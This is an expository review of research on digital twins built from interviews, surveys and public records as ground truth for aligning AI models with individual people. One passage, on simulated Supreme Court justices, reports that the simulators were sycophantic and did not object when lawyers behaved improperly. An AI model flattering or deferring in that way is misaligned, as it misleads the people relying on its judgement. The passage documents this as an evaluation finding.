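# Interview- and panel-based digital twins of ordinary people as ground truth for individual alignment

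## What is individual alignment, and what could serve as its ground truth?

Individual alignment is the fit between an AI system's behaviour and one person's values, views and preferences. These systems are mostly assistants that run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from vast amounts of text to produce text. To test the fit, researchers need a reliable record of what the person thinks and chooses, which they call the ground truth. Politicians and authors leave such a record in their votes and writings, but most people do not, so researchers have to ask them in a long interview, a survey or both.

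Suppose two brothers, Daniel and Tom, ask the same assistant whether their father should move into a nursing home. Daniel wants a clear recommendation and believes that families should look after their own. Tom wants to see the options and what they cost, resents advice, and cares most about what his father would choose. A reply that starts by recommending care at home suits Daniel and irritates Tom. A compromise may suit neither of them, even if most users would rate it highly, and a developer who looks only at average ratings won't see this.

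Developers have mostly aligned models with average preferences. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, describe current techniques as one-size-fits-all and review attempts to adapt models to individual preferences within ethical limits. A common intermediate approach sorts people by age, country, party or personality and aligns a model with each category. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, object that this hides differences within each category and can lead to stereotyping. They propose starting from the individual instead, which they call "individualistic alignment". *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses the phrase "individual alignment" for work that starts from a person's answers to the Portrait Values Questionnaire, a standard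 psychological measure of which values matter most to someone.

A system can match a group's overall answers exactly without predicting which member gave which answer. If 60 out of 100 people answer yes to a question and 40 answer no, a system that predicts 60 yeses and 40 noes matches the group exactly. But if it assigns those predictions at random, it will be right about only 52 people on average. A system that predicts yes for everybody gets the group badly wrong, yet it is right about 60 people. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) make the same point about experiments in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*: shuffling simulated answers among the participants would leave the average effect unchanged but remove any information about who gave which answer. Opinion polls and averages therefore cannot serve as ground truth for individual alignment, which requires a record that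 links each answer to the person who gave it.

### A record that the system has not seen

If a model is given Daniel's answer to a question and repeats it, the tester learns only that the model can copy. An assistant in daily use meets requests that its user has never made before, so the tester needs to know whether the model can use what it has learned about Daniel to infer things it hasn't been told. The tester therefore withholds some of the answers Daniel gave, called held-out answers, and uses them only for scoring. Public-figure test sets score a model against the documented views, votes or writings of prominent people, which may not be truly held out because the model may have read them during training.

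In the basic procedure, researchers collect a large body of material from one person and set some of the person's answers aside. They give the rest to a language model and instruct it to answer the questions whose answers they set aside as that person would. Then they compare the model's predictions with the person's answers. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of predictions that match. Averaging the scores for hundreds of people gives a figure for the whole method.

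Such a model is called a digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) defines a twin as a model built from one real person's answers and used to predict how that person would answer new questions. A persona is coarser, because the model receives only a few attributes, such as age, sex and party, and represents a whole segment of the population. Researchers can combine twins to represent any segment but can't recover individuals from a segment persona. Kinzinger and Hartmann accept that every twin leaves something out, since no set of inputs captures a person completely.

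Jiang and colleagues applied the procedure to existing data. They took the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about politics, religion, work and family, and rewrote 253 of its questions as plain statements that a respondent either had or had not chosen. For each of 800 real respondents, they showed a model up to 200 of the person's statements and asked it to pick the person's choice on 39 questions it had not seen. They averaged the results over three different sets of 39 so that the score depended less on which questions were chosen. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, picked correctly 54.8% of the time with no information about the person and 63.5% of the time with 200 statements. These 2024 scores are weak evidence about current models, but the comparison is still useful because it shows that GPT-4o could reach most of its 63.5% accuracy without knowing anything about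 the respondent.

Setting answers aside is hard because one answer often reveals another. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, then gave them surveys, a personality inventory and a series of economic games. The newest version of the study uses Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5. Whenever a survey-based twin had to predict the answer to an attitude question, the researchers deleted that question from its input. For personality, they deleted every item on the trait in question, because someone who calls herself talkative has largely revealed whether she is outgoing. The interviews could also reveal survey answers, so the team used a language model and then human reviewers to compare all 54,694 pairings of an interview question with a survey question,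 and dropped 27 survey questions that were too similar to interview questions.

Even after that, some answers turn up in the interviews unprompted. Park and colleagues estimate that the transcripts state the answer to about one in ten scored survey questions and give a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. Whether this is a flaw depends on what one wants to know. A good assistant should remember what its user has said, but finding an answer in a transcript is easier than inferring it, and a single accuracy figure combines the two.

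The attitude questions in that study come from the General Social Survey, which has asked nationally representative samples of American adults a standard core of questions on attitudes, behaviour and background since 1972 (NORC, *About the GSS*). Another source of individual records is the American Trends Panel, a group of roughly 10,000 randomly selected adults from across the United States whom Pew Research Center surveys repeatedly (Pew Research Center, *The American Trends Panel*). NORC and Pew did not design either survey for building twins. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) argues that a lack of high-quality ground truth has made twins harder to build and check, and some researchers now run surveys solely for building and checking them.

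### The twin under test and the twin as judge

The phrase "digital twins as ground truth" can mean two different things. In everything described so far, the person's own answers are the ground truth and researchers test the twin against them, so a poor twin correctly gets a low score.

A twin can also take the person's place and judge something else. For example, a company that wants to know which of two assistants Tom would prefer might ask his twin, because asking Tom takes time and money. The company then has no held-out answer to check the twin's verdict against, so any error the twin makes about Tom's preference carries over into the test of the assistants. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) built twins of 50 real shoppers from their profiles, shopping goals, session traces and feedback, then had the twins carry out shopping tasks and rate a shopping assistant. The 50 people had done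 the same tasks, so the twins could be compared with them. In larger automated tests, such a comparison is often impossible. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on retail tasks using simulated customers, though not twins of particular people, and found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer.

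*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows both roles in one experiment. The researchers brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI responses two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which, then ranked them. One model had been trained on that person's earlier ratings and another on everyone's pooled ratings. A third had a description of the person in its instructions, and the fourth was a generic model. The researchers then gave GPT-4o a profile of each participant's demographics, values and wishes for how an AI should behave, and had it play that participant and rank the same four models.

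The simulated users showed roughly which model people liked best overall, but they got an individual participant's favourite wrong more often than not. Across all participants, the strength of preference for each model correlated at 0.98 or better between simulated and real rankings, although one version of the simulation swapped the top two models. The simulator picked a participant's favourite in 40.1% of trials when it read that person's real conversations and in 32.3% when it held its own, compared with 25% for random guessing among four models. Participants were not perfectly consistent either, since their rankings agreed with the ratings they gave in the same trial about 68.8% of the time, but they agreed with themselves far more often than the simulator agreed with them. All the simulated users ran on GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, and a newer one might close part of the gap.

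Wang and colleagues study a more careful arrangement, in which twins supply some of the data and real people supply the rest. The human answers remain the standard, and researchers use them to correct the twins' average error. But this correction cannot add information about individuals that the twins' predictions lack. Only the person's own answers can serve as ground truth for individual alignment without further justification. A twin can serve as ground truth only after someone has checked it against the person, and then only for the kinds of questions the check covered.

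### How far people agree with themselves

A person's own answers are an imperfect standard because people change them. Test-retest agreement measures how often people give the same answer when a researcher asks them the same question again some weeks later. In the study by Park and colleagues, participants repeated the surveys after about two weeks and gave the same answer 79.5% of the time on the General Social Survey.

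That level of consistency is typical. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, found that across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of people changed their answer when asked an identical two-option question again, compared with the 50% expected if everyone answered at random. They also found that in a 1948 voter study, between 11% and 33% of respondents reported a different vote choice one month later, which suggests that decades of better survey practice have not made people's answers much more consistent.

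Jenke and King say such a figure measures only instability if nothing relevant happens between the two answers, respondents do not remember the earlier question, and people who drop out before the second round are as consistent as those who stay. The first two conditions are hard to meet together, since a long gap lets memory fade but gives opinions time to change. So in their own surveys, Jenke and King repeated the question within a single session and asked similar questions in between to distract respondents.

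Jenke and King attribute a large part of the instability in people's survey answers to randomness in human judgement itself. They argue that most of the instability is not explained by badly written questions, or by the old idea that many respondents have no real opinion and make something up. When they compared four questions from a national election survey with improved versions, the improved wording made no statistically significant difference to how many people changed their answers. If they are right, better questionnaires, longer interviews and stronger models will not remove this randomness.

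People's inconsistency limits how accurate a twin can be, but the limit can be somewhat higher than the retest agreement. Suppose a woman gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times in ten. If she answers twice, independently, she agrees with herself 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A twin that always predicts her usual answer will be right 90% of the time, and learning more about her could not improve that. With the 77% agreement that Jenke and King found, the best possible accuracy on two-option questions would be between 77%, if some people answer at random and the rest always repeat their answers, and about 87%, if everyone is equally inconsistent. Many researchers simply divide a twin's accuracy by the retest agreement and report the result as normalized accuracy, which is convenient but has its own faults.

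The length of time between test and retest also matters. Retest figures include real changes of mind, so, as *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) notes, they give only a lower bound on how reliable people's answers are. Park and colleagues compared their two-week figures with estimates from General Social Survey panels that re-interviewed people every two years, and found higher consistency over two weeks for 108 of 131 shared questions. Broad statements of preference may last longer than answers to single questions. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, 92.0% of participants agreed that the description they had written two years earlier of how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences. However, agreeing with a description on a screen is easier than writing it again, and 46.8% of participants edited theirs when given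 the chance.

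## What can public figures' records test, and where do they mislead?

Researchers can build a test set on public figures from existing votes, speeches, interviews or books, without conducting new interviews. The procedure is the same as for ordinary people, except that the model sometimes receives only a short description of the person instead of the rest of the record.

Testers like public figures' records because anyone can look up the answers and check the scoring. The records can also be long. *InterviewSim* (2026) draws on more than 11,000 hours of interviews with 1,000 public personalities from music, sport, science, business and other fields. That is about 11 hours per person, compared with the two hours Park and colleagues recorded with each participant. Legislators and judges also have to take positions on contested questions, such as gun control and abortion, that a survey respondent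 could skip.

### Votes, books and courtroom questions

Votes are the easiest material to score. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) uses roll-call votes, the only votes for which the Parliament publishes each member's choice. It covers 47 important votes from 2024, with 27,770 decisions by 710 members. For each decision, a language model received the member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European group (an alliance of national parties with similar politics). It also received speeches about the proposal from each group's representative, with the names of people and parties removed. The model then had to vote for, vote against or abstain.

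The researchers used a weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds the votes of each kind with few false alarms. More common kinds of vote count more heavily. About 77% of the real votes were in favour, so a model that always voted in favour would score 0.666. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, scored 0.793.

The member's party provided much of the information the model needed. In a follow-up, a smaller version of Llama scored 0.681 with the name alone, 0.722 with the name and national party, and 0.728 with the full description. The best model also picked the majority position of a European group in 86% of cases. For the centre-left and progressive groups, most of its mistakes concerned members who broke with their group. Those members matter most in a test of individual alignment, because anyone who knows the group's position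 can predict how the others will vote.

The researchers also used these votes to check how stable the simulated politicians' positions were. When they replaced the speeches with invented ones that argued the opposite, simulated members of far-left and far-right groups changed their votes much more often than centrists did. Without any persona, the models voted much like the Parliament's centrist and progressive groups. So the simulation was least stable for the politicians whose views differed most from the model's default positions, which wouldn't be visible in an overall score.

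Books call for a different kind of test, because a philosophical answer can't be marked right or wrong like a vote. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser further trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Then they asked people to pick Dennett's answer from the five. The 25 experts on Dennett's work chose correctly 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%.

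This measures whether the model could write like Dennett, not whether it reached his conclusions. A specialist can mistake the model's answer for Dennett's because he might well have said it, even if he took a different position when asked.

Realistic output can hide other faults too. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) simulated the questions that individual US Supreme Court justices ask lawyers, using transcripts from 62 cases argued in 2024. Human readers often found the simulated questions realistic, but the simulators asked too narrow a range of question types and were sycophantic. To test for sycophancy, the researchers had lawyers behave improperly or suddenly argue for the other side, and checked whether the simulated justice objected. Asking readers which question looked more realistic would not have exposed either problem.

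### What the model already knows

*AI YOU Town* (2026) distinguishes simulating public figures, which relies on a model's stored knowledge, from simulating a private individual, whose changing preferences and behaviour the model has to infer. A model trained on large parts of the internet has training data that includes information about Bernie Sanders but not about private individuals like Daniel or Tom. A high score on senators may therefore reflect simple recall, and it need not carry over to people the model has to learn about from scratch.

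A language model can place well-known politicians on an ideological scale using only its stored knowledge. Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, gave GPT-3.5 only the names, parties and states of two US senators at a time and asked which was more liberal or more conservative. They did this for all 5,151 pairs among 102 senators, then used a standard statistical method to turn the answers into a scale. This scale correlated at 0.967 with the most widely used measure of senators' ideology, which political scientists calculate from roll-call votes. Much of that agreement comes from telling Democrats and Republicans apart, since the correlation was 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. O'Hagan and Schein (2023), in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, also produced ideological scales of legislators that closely matched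 existing ones.

This is useful to a political scientist who wants to measure senators, but it is a problem for testing whether a model can learn about a person from supplied material, because the model places the senators well without any.

The model may also store something closer to a politician's reputation than to the politician's behaviour. The roll-call scale puts Sanders nearer the centre than one might expect, because he occasionally votes against the Democrats. But GPT-3.5 ranked him the most liberal senator, and political activists in a separate survey also placed him at the liberal end. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) likewise describes measures of this type as much closer to how people perceive politicians than to how politicians act. A twin of Sanders could therefore sound right to most readers because it matches his public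 image.

As a precaution, researchers can test only on answers newer than the model's training data. Kreutner and colleagues chose Llama 3 because its training data ended before the first vote they tested. Wu and colleagues made a second scale for gun control and checked it against votes on a 2022 gun-safety law, which the Senate passed after GPT-3.5's training data ended. The scale helped predict which Republicans voted for the law, even after they accounted for general ideology. This precaution keeps the tested answers out of the training data, but not other information about the person. The same votes may also be unsuitable for testing later models, since developers may have trained those models on text that reports them.

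A study of judges comes closer to separating memory from learning. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) asked models to predict the judgment of a particular judge, who might have agreed with the court or dissented. Without any information about the judge, the models matched the court's opinion in 90.88% of cases, while always choosing the more frequent answer would have matched it in 57.27%. The researchers conclude that the models mostly recalled how the cases had ended.

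The dissents make it possible to discount recall of the outcome. A dissenting judge reaches the opposite answer from the court, so a model that only recalls the outcome gets every dissent wrong and scores 50% overall if dissents and court opinions count equally. The researchers then gave the models a profile of each judge, built from the judge's past opinions. Accuracy on dissents rose by 31.42 percentage points on average, while accuracy on court opinions fell by 7.94 points, which brought the overall score to nearly 62%. The models had learned something about the judges from the profiles. But if the test had used only court opinions, a model with no information about the judge would have scored over 90%, and the profiles would have appeared harmful.

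### Changing the name

A researcher could measure how much fame helps a model predict someone's opinions by giving it the same amount of material about well-known and unknown people and comparing its accuracy on their held-out opinions. There is little direct evidence of this kind. Peng and Chen (2026) note in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* that methods for testing simulations of lesser-known people remain limited, largely because good data about such people are hard to collect. They tested simulations of fictional characters instead and replaced each character's name with a placeholder.

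The effect was small. On a Chinese benchmark that scores from 1 to 5 how faithfully a model plays a character, hiding the name lowered GPT-4o's average from 2.884 to 2.792. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average fell by 0.022, which was not statistically significant, and Llama 3.1's did not fall. However, Peng and Chen hid only the name of the character the model was playing. A profile of Harry Potter would still mention his friends Ron and Hermione, so a model could easily work out who he was. The experiment may therefore understate how much the models relied on memory.

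Replacing names with placeholders can also lower scores for reasons unrelated to fame. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) hid names in ordinary benchmark questions, including one about solar eclipses where codes replaced "Earth" and "Sun". Average performance stayed the same or fell slightly. A small drop after removing a name is therefore weak evidence that the model had memorised the person.

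*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) describes an experiment that avoided placeholders by swapping one name for another. Models rated a job applicant from a profile with little information, and researchers changed the applicant's name. When the applicant had exactly the same name as a prominent public figure, the leadership rating rose by 0.22 points with GPT-5.6 Luna and by 0.28 points with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Using only the figure's first name or surname, or a nearly identical name, had almost no effect. The Gemini result held up in a second sample, but the GPT result was weaker there. The experiment suggests that these recent models can fill gaps in a thin profile with what they associate with a name. However, it measured how the models rated people, not how they predicted those people's opinions.

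How much information a model holds about a person probably depends on how famous they are. *NAMESAKES* (2026) tested this with image-generating models, using 1,269 entries that ranged from very famous people to obscure ones with a Wikipedia page. Generated faces tended to look more like the real person when that person's page had more views, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53. Most members of the European Parliament are far less famous than Sanders, and the smaller Llama model seemed to hold little information about them. Its score when given only names was barely above the baseline, and it mentioned the correct European group at least once for only 150 of 653 members. A larger or newer model might hold more.

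Testers can run this name-only check on any public figure and count only the improvement from the supplied material. This works less well for the most famous people, because a model that already predicts them accurately has little room to improve.

### Public positions and private views

Even a model with no memory of a politician would be learning from what the politician did in public. A vote reflects pressure from parties, voters and allies as well as personal conviction. Kreutner and colleagues point out that when the national party and European group of a member of the European Parliament disagree, the member has to weigh the two. The national party decides who stands at the next election, while the European group affects the member's career and influence in the Parliament. Members sometimes abstain for such reasons, but the best model almost never predicted an abstention. Most abstentions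 came from groups that usually opposed the proposals.

A model could therefore represent a member's convictions perfectly and still predict the vote wrongly, or predict it correctly from the party's position alone. This matters little if the aim is to predict votes, but an assistant that helps the same politician choose a school for her children must work from her own views.

Staff often draft public figures' speeches, so a model that learns from a minister's speeches may be learning the style and positions of several people in the minister's office. To measure how much this distorts a simulation, researchers would need to compare the public record with a private one. Few public figures would provide one, so direct evidence is scarce. Ordinary people also adjust what they tell an interviewer, but they usually have no voters or party leaders to please.

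Records from the US Federal Reserve allow an unusual, though partial, comparison of what officials say in public and in private. In *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, Helm and Dassori (2026) built personas of 17 of the 19 members of the committee that sets US interest rates, using speeches, testimony, press conferences and transcripts of the committee's meetings, which become public after five years. They combined these sources to predict rate decisions, but one could instead build one persona from a member's speeches and another from the transcripts, and see where the two differ. The transcripts would not fully reveal private views, because members know that the public will eventually read them.

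### Unusual people who answer only once

People who become prominent in politics tend to hold clear positions, stick to them and explain them well. Their opinions also tend to go together in predictable ways, which is why a member's party was almost as useful to the model as the full description. Many people have less predictable combinations of views. Someone might want higher taxes and tighter immigration rules but have no opinion on gun control. A method that works on politicians may do worse on such people, and testing it on politicians would not show this. Samples of ordinary people also have gaps, but they aren't limited to people with public careers.

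The amount of material also varies widely between public figures, and more material does not always make a person easier to recognise. Helm and Dassori had 285 documents from the chair of the Federal Reserve's committee but only six from one regional bank president. They asked the personas built from each person's documents the same 30 questions about monetary policy, then trained a classifier to tell which persona had given each answer. It was right 48% of the time on average, compared with about 6% for guessing. The persona built from six documents was the easiest to recognise, at 93%. Helm and Dassori suggest that the chair and the governors, who have the longest records, usually keep their positions closely aligned. If so, much of their material expresses a shared position and reveals little about the individual.

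Researchers don't retest public figures, and a parliament doesn't repeat a vote to check its members' consistency. Nobody therefore knows what score a perfect model of each member would get in the test by Kreutner and colleagues, or how far 0.793 is from that score. Politicians may well repeat themselves more reliably than survey respondents do, since changing a public position can hurt them politically, but that would show that the position is stable, not necessarily that the opinion behind it is.

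Helm and Dassori found a partial substitute for a retest. They showed the personas the opening words of real statements, had them write the rest, and measured how easily a classifier could tell the results from the member's own words. On a scale from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (always detected), the personas scored 0.23. Two samples of a member's own statements scored 0.15 against each other, so no persona could be expected to score lower. The comparison gives a limit for wording but not for opinions. Dennett, too, answered each of his ten questions only once, and he later wished he had added something to one answer. Even a philosopher's carefully written answers may vary from day to day.

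### When a public record is the better test

A long public record is better than a two-hour interview for some purposes, such as testing whether a model can follow the way someone reasons. Survey answers include few reasons, while a judge's opinions contain both conclusions and the reasons for them, often over decades. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, a 2026 benchmark paper, uses researchers' publications for this purpose, on the view that the introduction to a scientific paper shows how its author approaches a problem.

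Votes can also be used to compare an AI system's own behaviour with that of known people. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) collected 1,221 votes from the US Congress, asked language models to vote as if they were members, and placed the models on the same map as the real legislators. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) does something similar with political parties in several countries. Both studies aim to find out whose politics a model resembles by default. The model doesn't have to learn about anyone, and readers can easily interpret the result because they know the politicians or parties on the map.

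Some public records also concern people who are not famous. *Point of Order* (2025) uses recordings of local public meetings and checks whether a simulated speaker's comments agree with the vote the speaker later casts. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) studied 18,937 French appeal-court rulings by pseudonymized judges on where children should live. He trained separate models on individual judges' past rulings and found stable patterns that did not carry over to other judges. A language model extracted the facts of each case and conventional machine-learning methods predicted the rulings, so the study did not test digital twins. But it shows that a public record can contain information about an individual even when the name is hidden. That record covers only what the judge does in court, so an assistant could not learn from it how she wants to discuss her own father's care.

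## How closely do twins built from two-hour interviews match their subjects?

In Park and colleagues' study of 1,052 American adults, twins built from a two-hour interview gave the same survey answers as their subjects 69.4% of the time. Twins that also had the subject's other survey answers reached 72.8%. The subjects repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time two weeks later, so the best of these twins came fairly close to their subjects' own consistency. They did much worse at predicting what people did with real money.

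### An interview by voice with an AI

In the early summer of 2024, participants spoke to an interviewer that they had been told beforehand was an AI. It used a shortened version of a script that sociologists had developed for the American Voices Project, which interviews a representative sample of Americans for about three hours each. Because others had written the script for another purpose, the researchers could not have tailored it to the surveys that the twins would later predict.

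The interview opens with a request for the person's life story and allows a little over ten minutes for the answer. It then covers family, neighbourhood, daily routine, the police, politics, race, health, religion, money and work. Political views get about five minutes. The last question is what the person values most in life.

A text-to-speech program read each scripted question aloud, and OpenAI's Whisper software transcribed the reply. GPT-4o then decided whether to ask a follow-up question or move on, within a time limit the researchers had set for each question. If someone said she was born in New Hampshire and enjoyed nature there, it might ask about her favourite trails. If someone said he was a dentist when asked about his profession, it would move on. Language models of the time could miss details in a very long prompt, so GPT-4o worked from short notes on what the participant had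 said so far, plus the last 5,000 characters of the conversation.

On average, the interviewer asked 82 follow-up questions in addition to the 99 in the script, and a participant's answers totaled 6,491 words. The standard deviation was about 2,500 words, so some twins were built from much more material than others.

The team had tested the AI interviewer in 35 pilot interviews, ten of them conducted by humans for comparison. The researchers judged the AI's transcripts to be about as good as the human interviewers', and twins built from either kind predicted survey answers about equally well. With so few pilots, though, they could easily have missed a modest difference.

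### What the twins had to predict

After the interview, participants answered 177 multiple-choice questions and six numerical ones from the General Social Survey, then a 44-item personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games for money and took part in five short experiments. About two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. By the recruitment firm's count, 1,458 people finished the first round, and the 1,052 who also finished the second are the study's sample.

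To build a twin, the researchers put a person's entire interview transcript into a language model's prompt, followed by up to four survey questions with their answer options. They instructed the model to answer exactly as this person would, using only what it could infer about them. The model was not trained on the person, so twins differ only in their transcripts. In the first version of the study, GPT-4o also received notes on the transcript written from the viewpoint of various social sciences and had to reason through each answer option. Claude Opus 5.5 did just as well without either, and longer reasoning made no difference on the 64 people used to choose the settings.

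The researchers compared the interview twins with several alternatives. Demographic twins received only the person's age, gender, race, political ideology and party. Others received a short paragraph in which participants described themselves as they might to a stranger. Survey twins received the person's other answers to the General Social Survey and the personality questionnaire, and combined twins received those answers and the interview.

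The team dropped 27 survey questions for being too close to interview questions. Most were about background facts. For example, both the survey and the interview asked whether the participant's mother had worked for pay for at least a year while the participant was growing up. The team also dropped the question about star signs, because the interview asks for a date of birth. The interview twins scored 69.4% on the remaining 150 questions but would have scored 72.4% on all 177, so including questions that the interview already answers can raise a twin's score.

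### The 85% figure from 2024

The first version of this study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, reported that twins running on GPT-4o replicated people's survey answers 85% as accurately as people replicated their own. Many readers know the study for this earlier figure. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the study, *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, repeated the figure but warned that such twins still had some way to go before anyone could rely on them. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a paper that simulates how Canadians would judge their country's AI strategy, still cites the figure as background.

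The twins gave the right answer to 68.85% of the 177 questions. Participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time, and dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalized accuracy of about 0.85, which is easy to misread as the share of questions the twins got right.

The test became harder between 2024 and 2026, though the raw scores are almost the same. On the 150 questions left after overlapping ones were removed, the GPT-4o interview twins scored 65.6%, or 0.83 after normalization. With Claude Opus 5.5, the twins scored 69.4%, or 0.88 normalized, and adding survey answers raised the normalized score to 0.92. The 2026 version mostly reports raw accuracy alongside people's own consistency, which is harder to misread.

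The revision also changed the 2024 conclusion that interviews worked better than surveys. In a sample of 100 participants, survey twins had then had a normalized accuracy of only 0.76, but the researchers had withheld every answer in the same category as the question being predicted. In the 2026 version, they withhold only the answer to the question itself, and survey twins do as well as interview twins. The newer model is probably not the main reason, because GPT-4o's survey twins also came within a point of its interview twins under the new rule. The apparent advantage of interviews therefore seems to have come largely from how much survey material the researchers withheld. The 2026 rule suits a tester who has already asked Daniel about care for the elderly and wants the twin to use his answers on related questions, while the stricter 2024 rule better shows how a twin handles an unfamiliar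 subject.

### Survey answers

The table gives the 2026 results for Claude Opus 5.5. Higher is better for survey answers, but the personality and game results are average errors, so lower is better.

| What the model received | Survey answers matched | Personality error (scale of 1 to 5) | Game error (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 0.63 | 0.27 |
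| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Picking answers at random would have matched 35.2% of survey answers. A simulation based on five demographic facts did far better, partly because many questions have one answer that most people give. Simulations based on the interview scored nine percentage points higher than the demographic one, while those based on people's own short descriptions of themselves did no better than it.

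Interviews and surveys seem to contain somewhat different information. The interview twins were better on background, work and religion, and the survey twins were better on civil liberties, confidence in institutions and questions about gender and family. Twins built from both sources beat the other two kinds in every section of the survey.

The interview twins were weakest on attitudes, which matter a great deal for individual alignment. Park and colleagues also measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers match no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they match perfectly. On facts and behaviour, the interview twins scored 0.46 and participants' own repeated answers scored 0.63. On political attitudes, the twins scored 0.28 and the repeated answers scored 0.56. Adding survey answers raised the twins' score on political attitudes to 0.41. A twin may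 therefore be accurate about much of Tom's job and upbringing but still predict his opinions poorly.

Survey twins may also have scored well partly because they were tested on answers from the same survey round as the answers they worked from. When the researchers scored the same predictions against answers from two weeks later, survey twins fell from 69.3% to 67.7% and combined twins from 72.8% to 70.7%, while interview twins lost less than a point. Someone's mood on the day, or the way they read the answer options, could affect many of their answers at once, and a survey twin would pick this up. To measure how well a twin captures someone's lasting views, testers should therefore score it against answers from another day.

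In a second run, 200 interview twins repeated their survey answers 96% of the time, while the people they represented repeated theirs 80% of the time when surveyed again. Running a twin repeatedly and taking its most frequent answer would therefore correct few of its mistakes.

### Models trained on other people's answers

To judge whether 72.8% is good, the researchers trained conventional prediction models on the same data. One method used decision trees, which learn to predict an answer by repeatedly splitting people into groups according to their other answers. For each survey question, the trees learned from about 840 participants who had answered it, then predicted the answers of the rest. They matched 72.6% of them, almost the same as the combined twins. With only 200 participants, they matched 69.8%, about the same as the interview twins.

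The trees needed hundreds of people's answers to the exact question, whereas the twins needed none from the study. This is an advantage when predicting how someone would respond to something new. But Claude may have learned from public sources how Americans usually answer the General Social Survey, which would make these questions easier to predict than ones nobody has asked before.

A language model can also learn from other participants. The team trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on some participants' interviews and surveys together with their answers, then had it predict the answers of participants it had not seen. Training raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%, which closed about a third of the gap between the combined twins' accuracy and people's own consistency. The same model trained on demographics alone reached only 62.2%, so most of the improvement depended on having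 detailed material about each person.

The 75.2% accuracy shows that the combined twins missed some of what the interviews and surveys could reveal. But the method requires a large group of people who have already answered the same questions, and an assistant handling a new request from Daniel has no such group to learn from.

### Personality

The personality questionnaire scores each person from 1 to 5 on each of the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Simulations based on demographics were off by 0.65 points on average, the same error as assigning everybody the sample's average scores. Interviews reduced the error to 0.57, survey answers to 0.49 and the combination to 0.47. Participants' own scores changed by 0.30 points between the two rounds.

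The study also reports correlations: 0.73 for demographic simulations, 0.83 for interview twins, 0.86 for combined twins and 0.95 for participants' own repeated scores. These measure how closely the pattern of high and low scores across the five traits matches the person's own. Many people probably share a broadly similar pattern, for example because they rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a model can score well with little information about the individual. That would explain why demographic simulations reached 0.73 even though their error was no better than the sample average's.

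A stricter test is whether the twins match differences between people on each trait, for example whether the twins of more extraverted people are also more extraverted. On this test, interview twins' scores correlated at 0.56 with their subjects' scores, while the subjects' own scores correlated at 0.86 when they were measured twice. The interview twins' scores also exaggerated the contrast between a person's high and low traits and were often too high or too low overall, so their average error was larger than the survey twins', even though both matched the shape of a person's profile about equally often.

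### The economic games

Unlike surveys, which record what people say about themselves, the games recorded what participants did when they could earn a bonus of up to $10. In the dictator game, a player splits $5 with another participant, who has no say. In the trust game, one player can send part of $3 to another, who receives triple the amount and decides how much to send back. The researchers counted sending and returning as separate games.

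In the public goods game, four players each decide how much of $4 to put into a common pot, which then doubles and is shared equally. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each earn $6 if both cooperate and $4 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player earns $2 and the other earns $8.

Park and colleagues found that no twin built by prompting predicted these choices more closely than the sample average. Predicting the average choice in each game gave an error of 0.28, compared with 0.28 for interview twins and 0.29 for combined twins. The small differences between the types of twin were not statistically significant. The trained Qwen model reached 0.24, but only by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

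Claude's default behaviour seems to have made the twins less accurate. With no information about a person, Claude sent half the money in the trust game, put half into the common pot and always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Real participants sent 68%, contributed 74% and cooperated 64% of the time. The combined twins sent 52% and contributed 56%, so hours of material about a person barely moved them from the model's default in those two games. They came close to real behaviour only in the prisoner's dilemma, where they cooperated 70% of the time.

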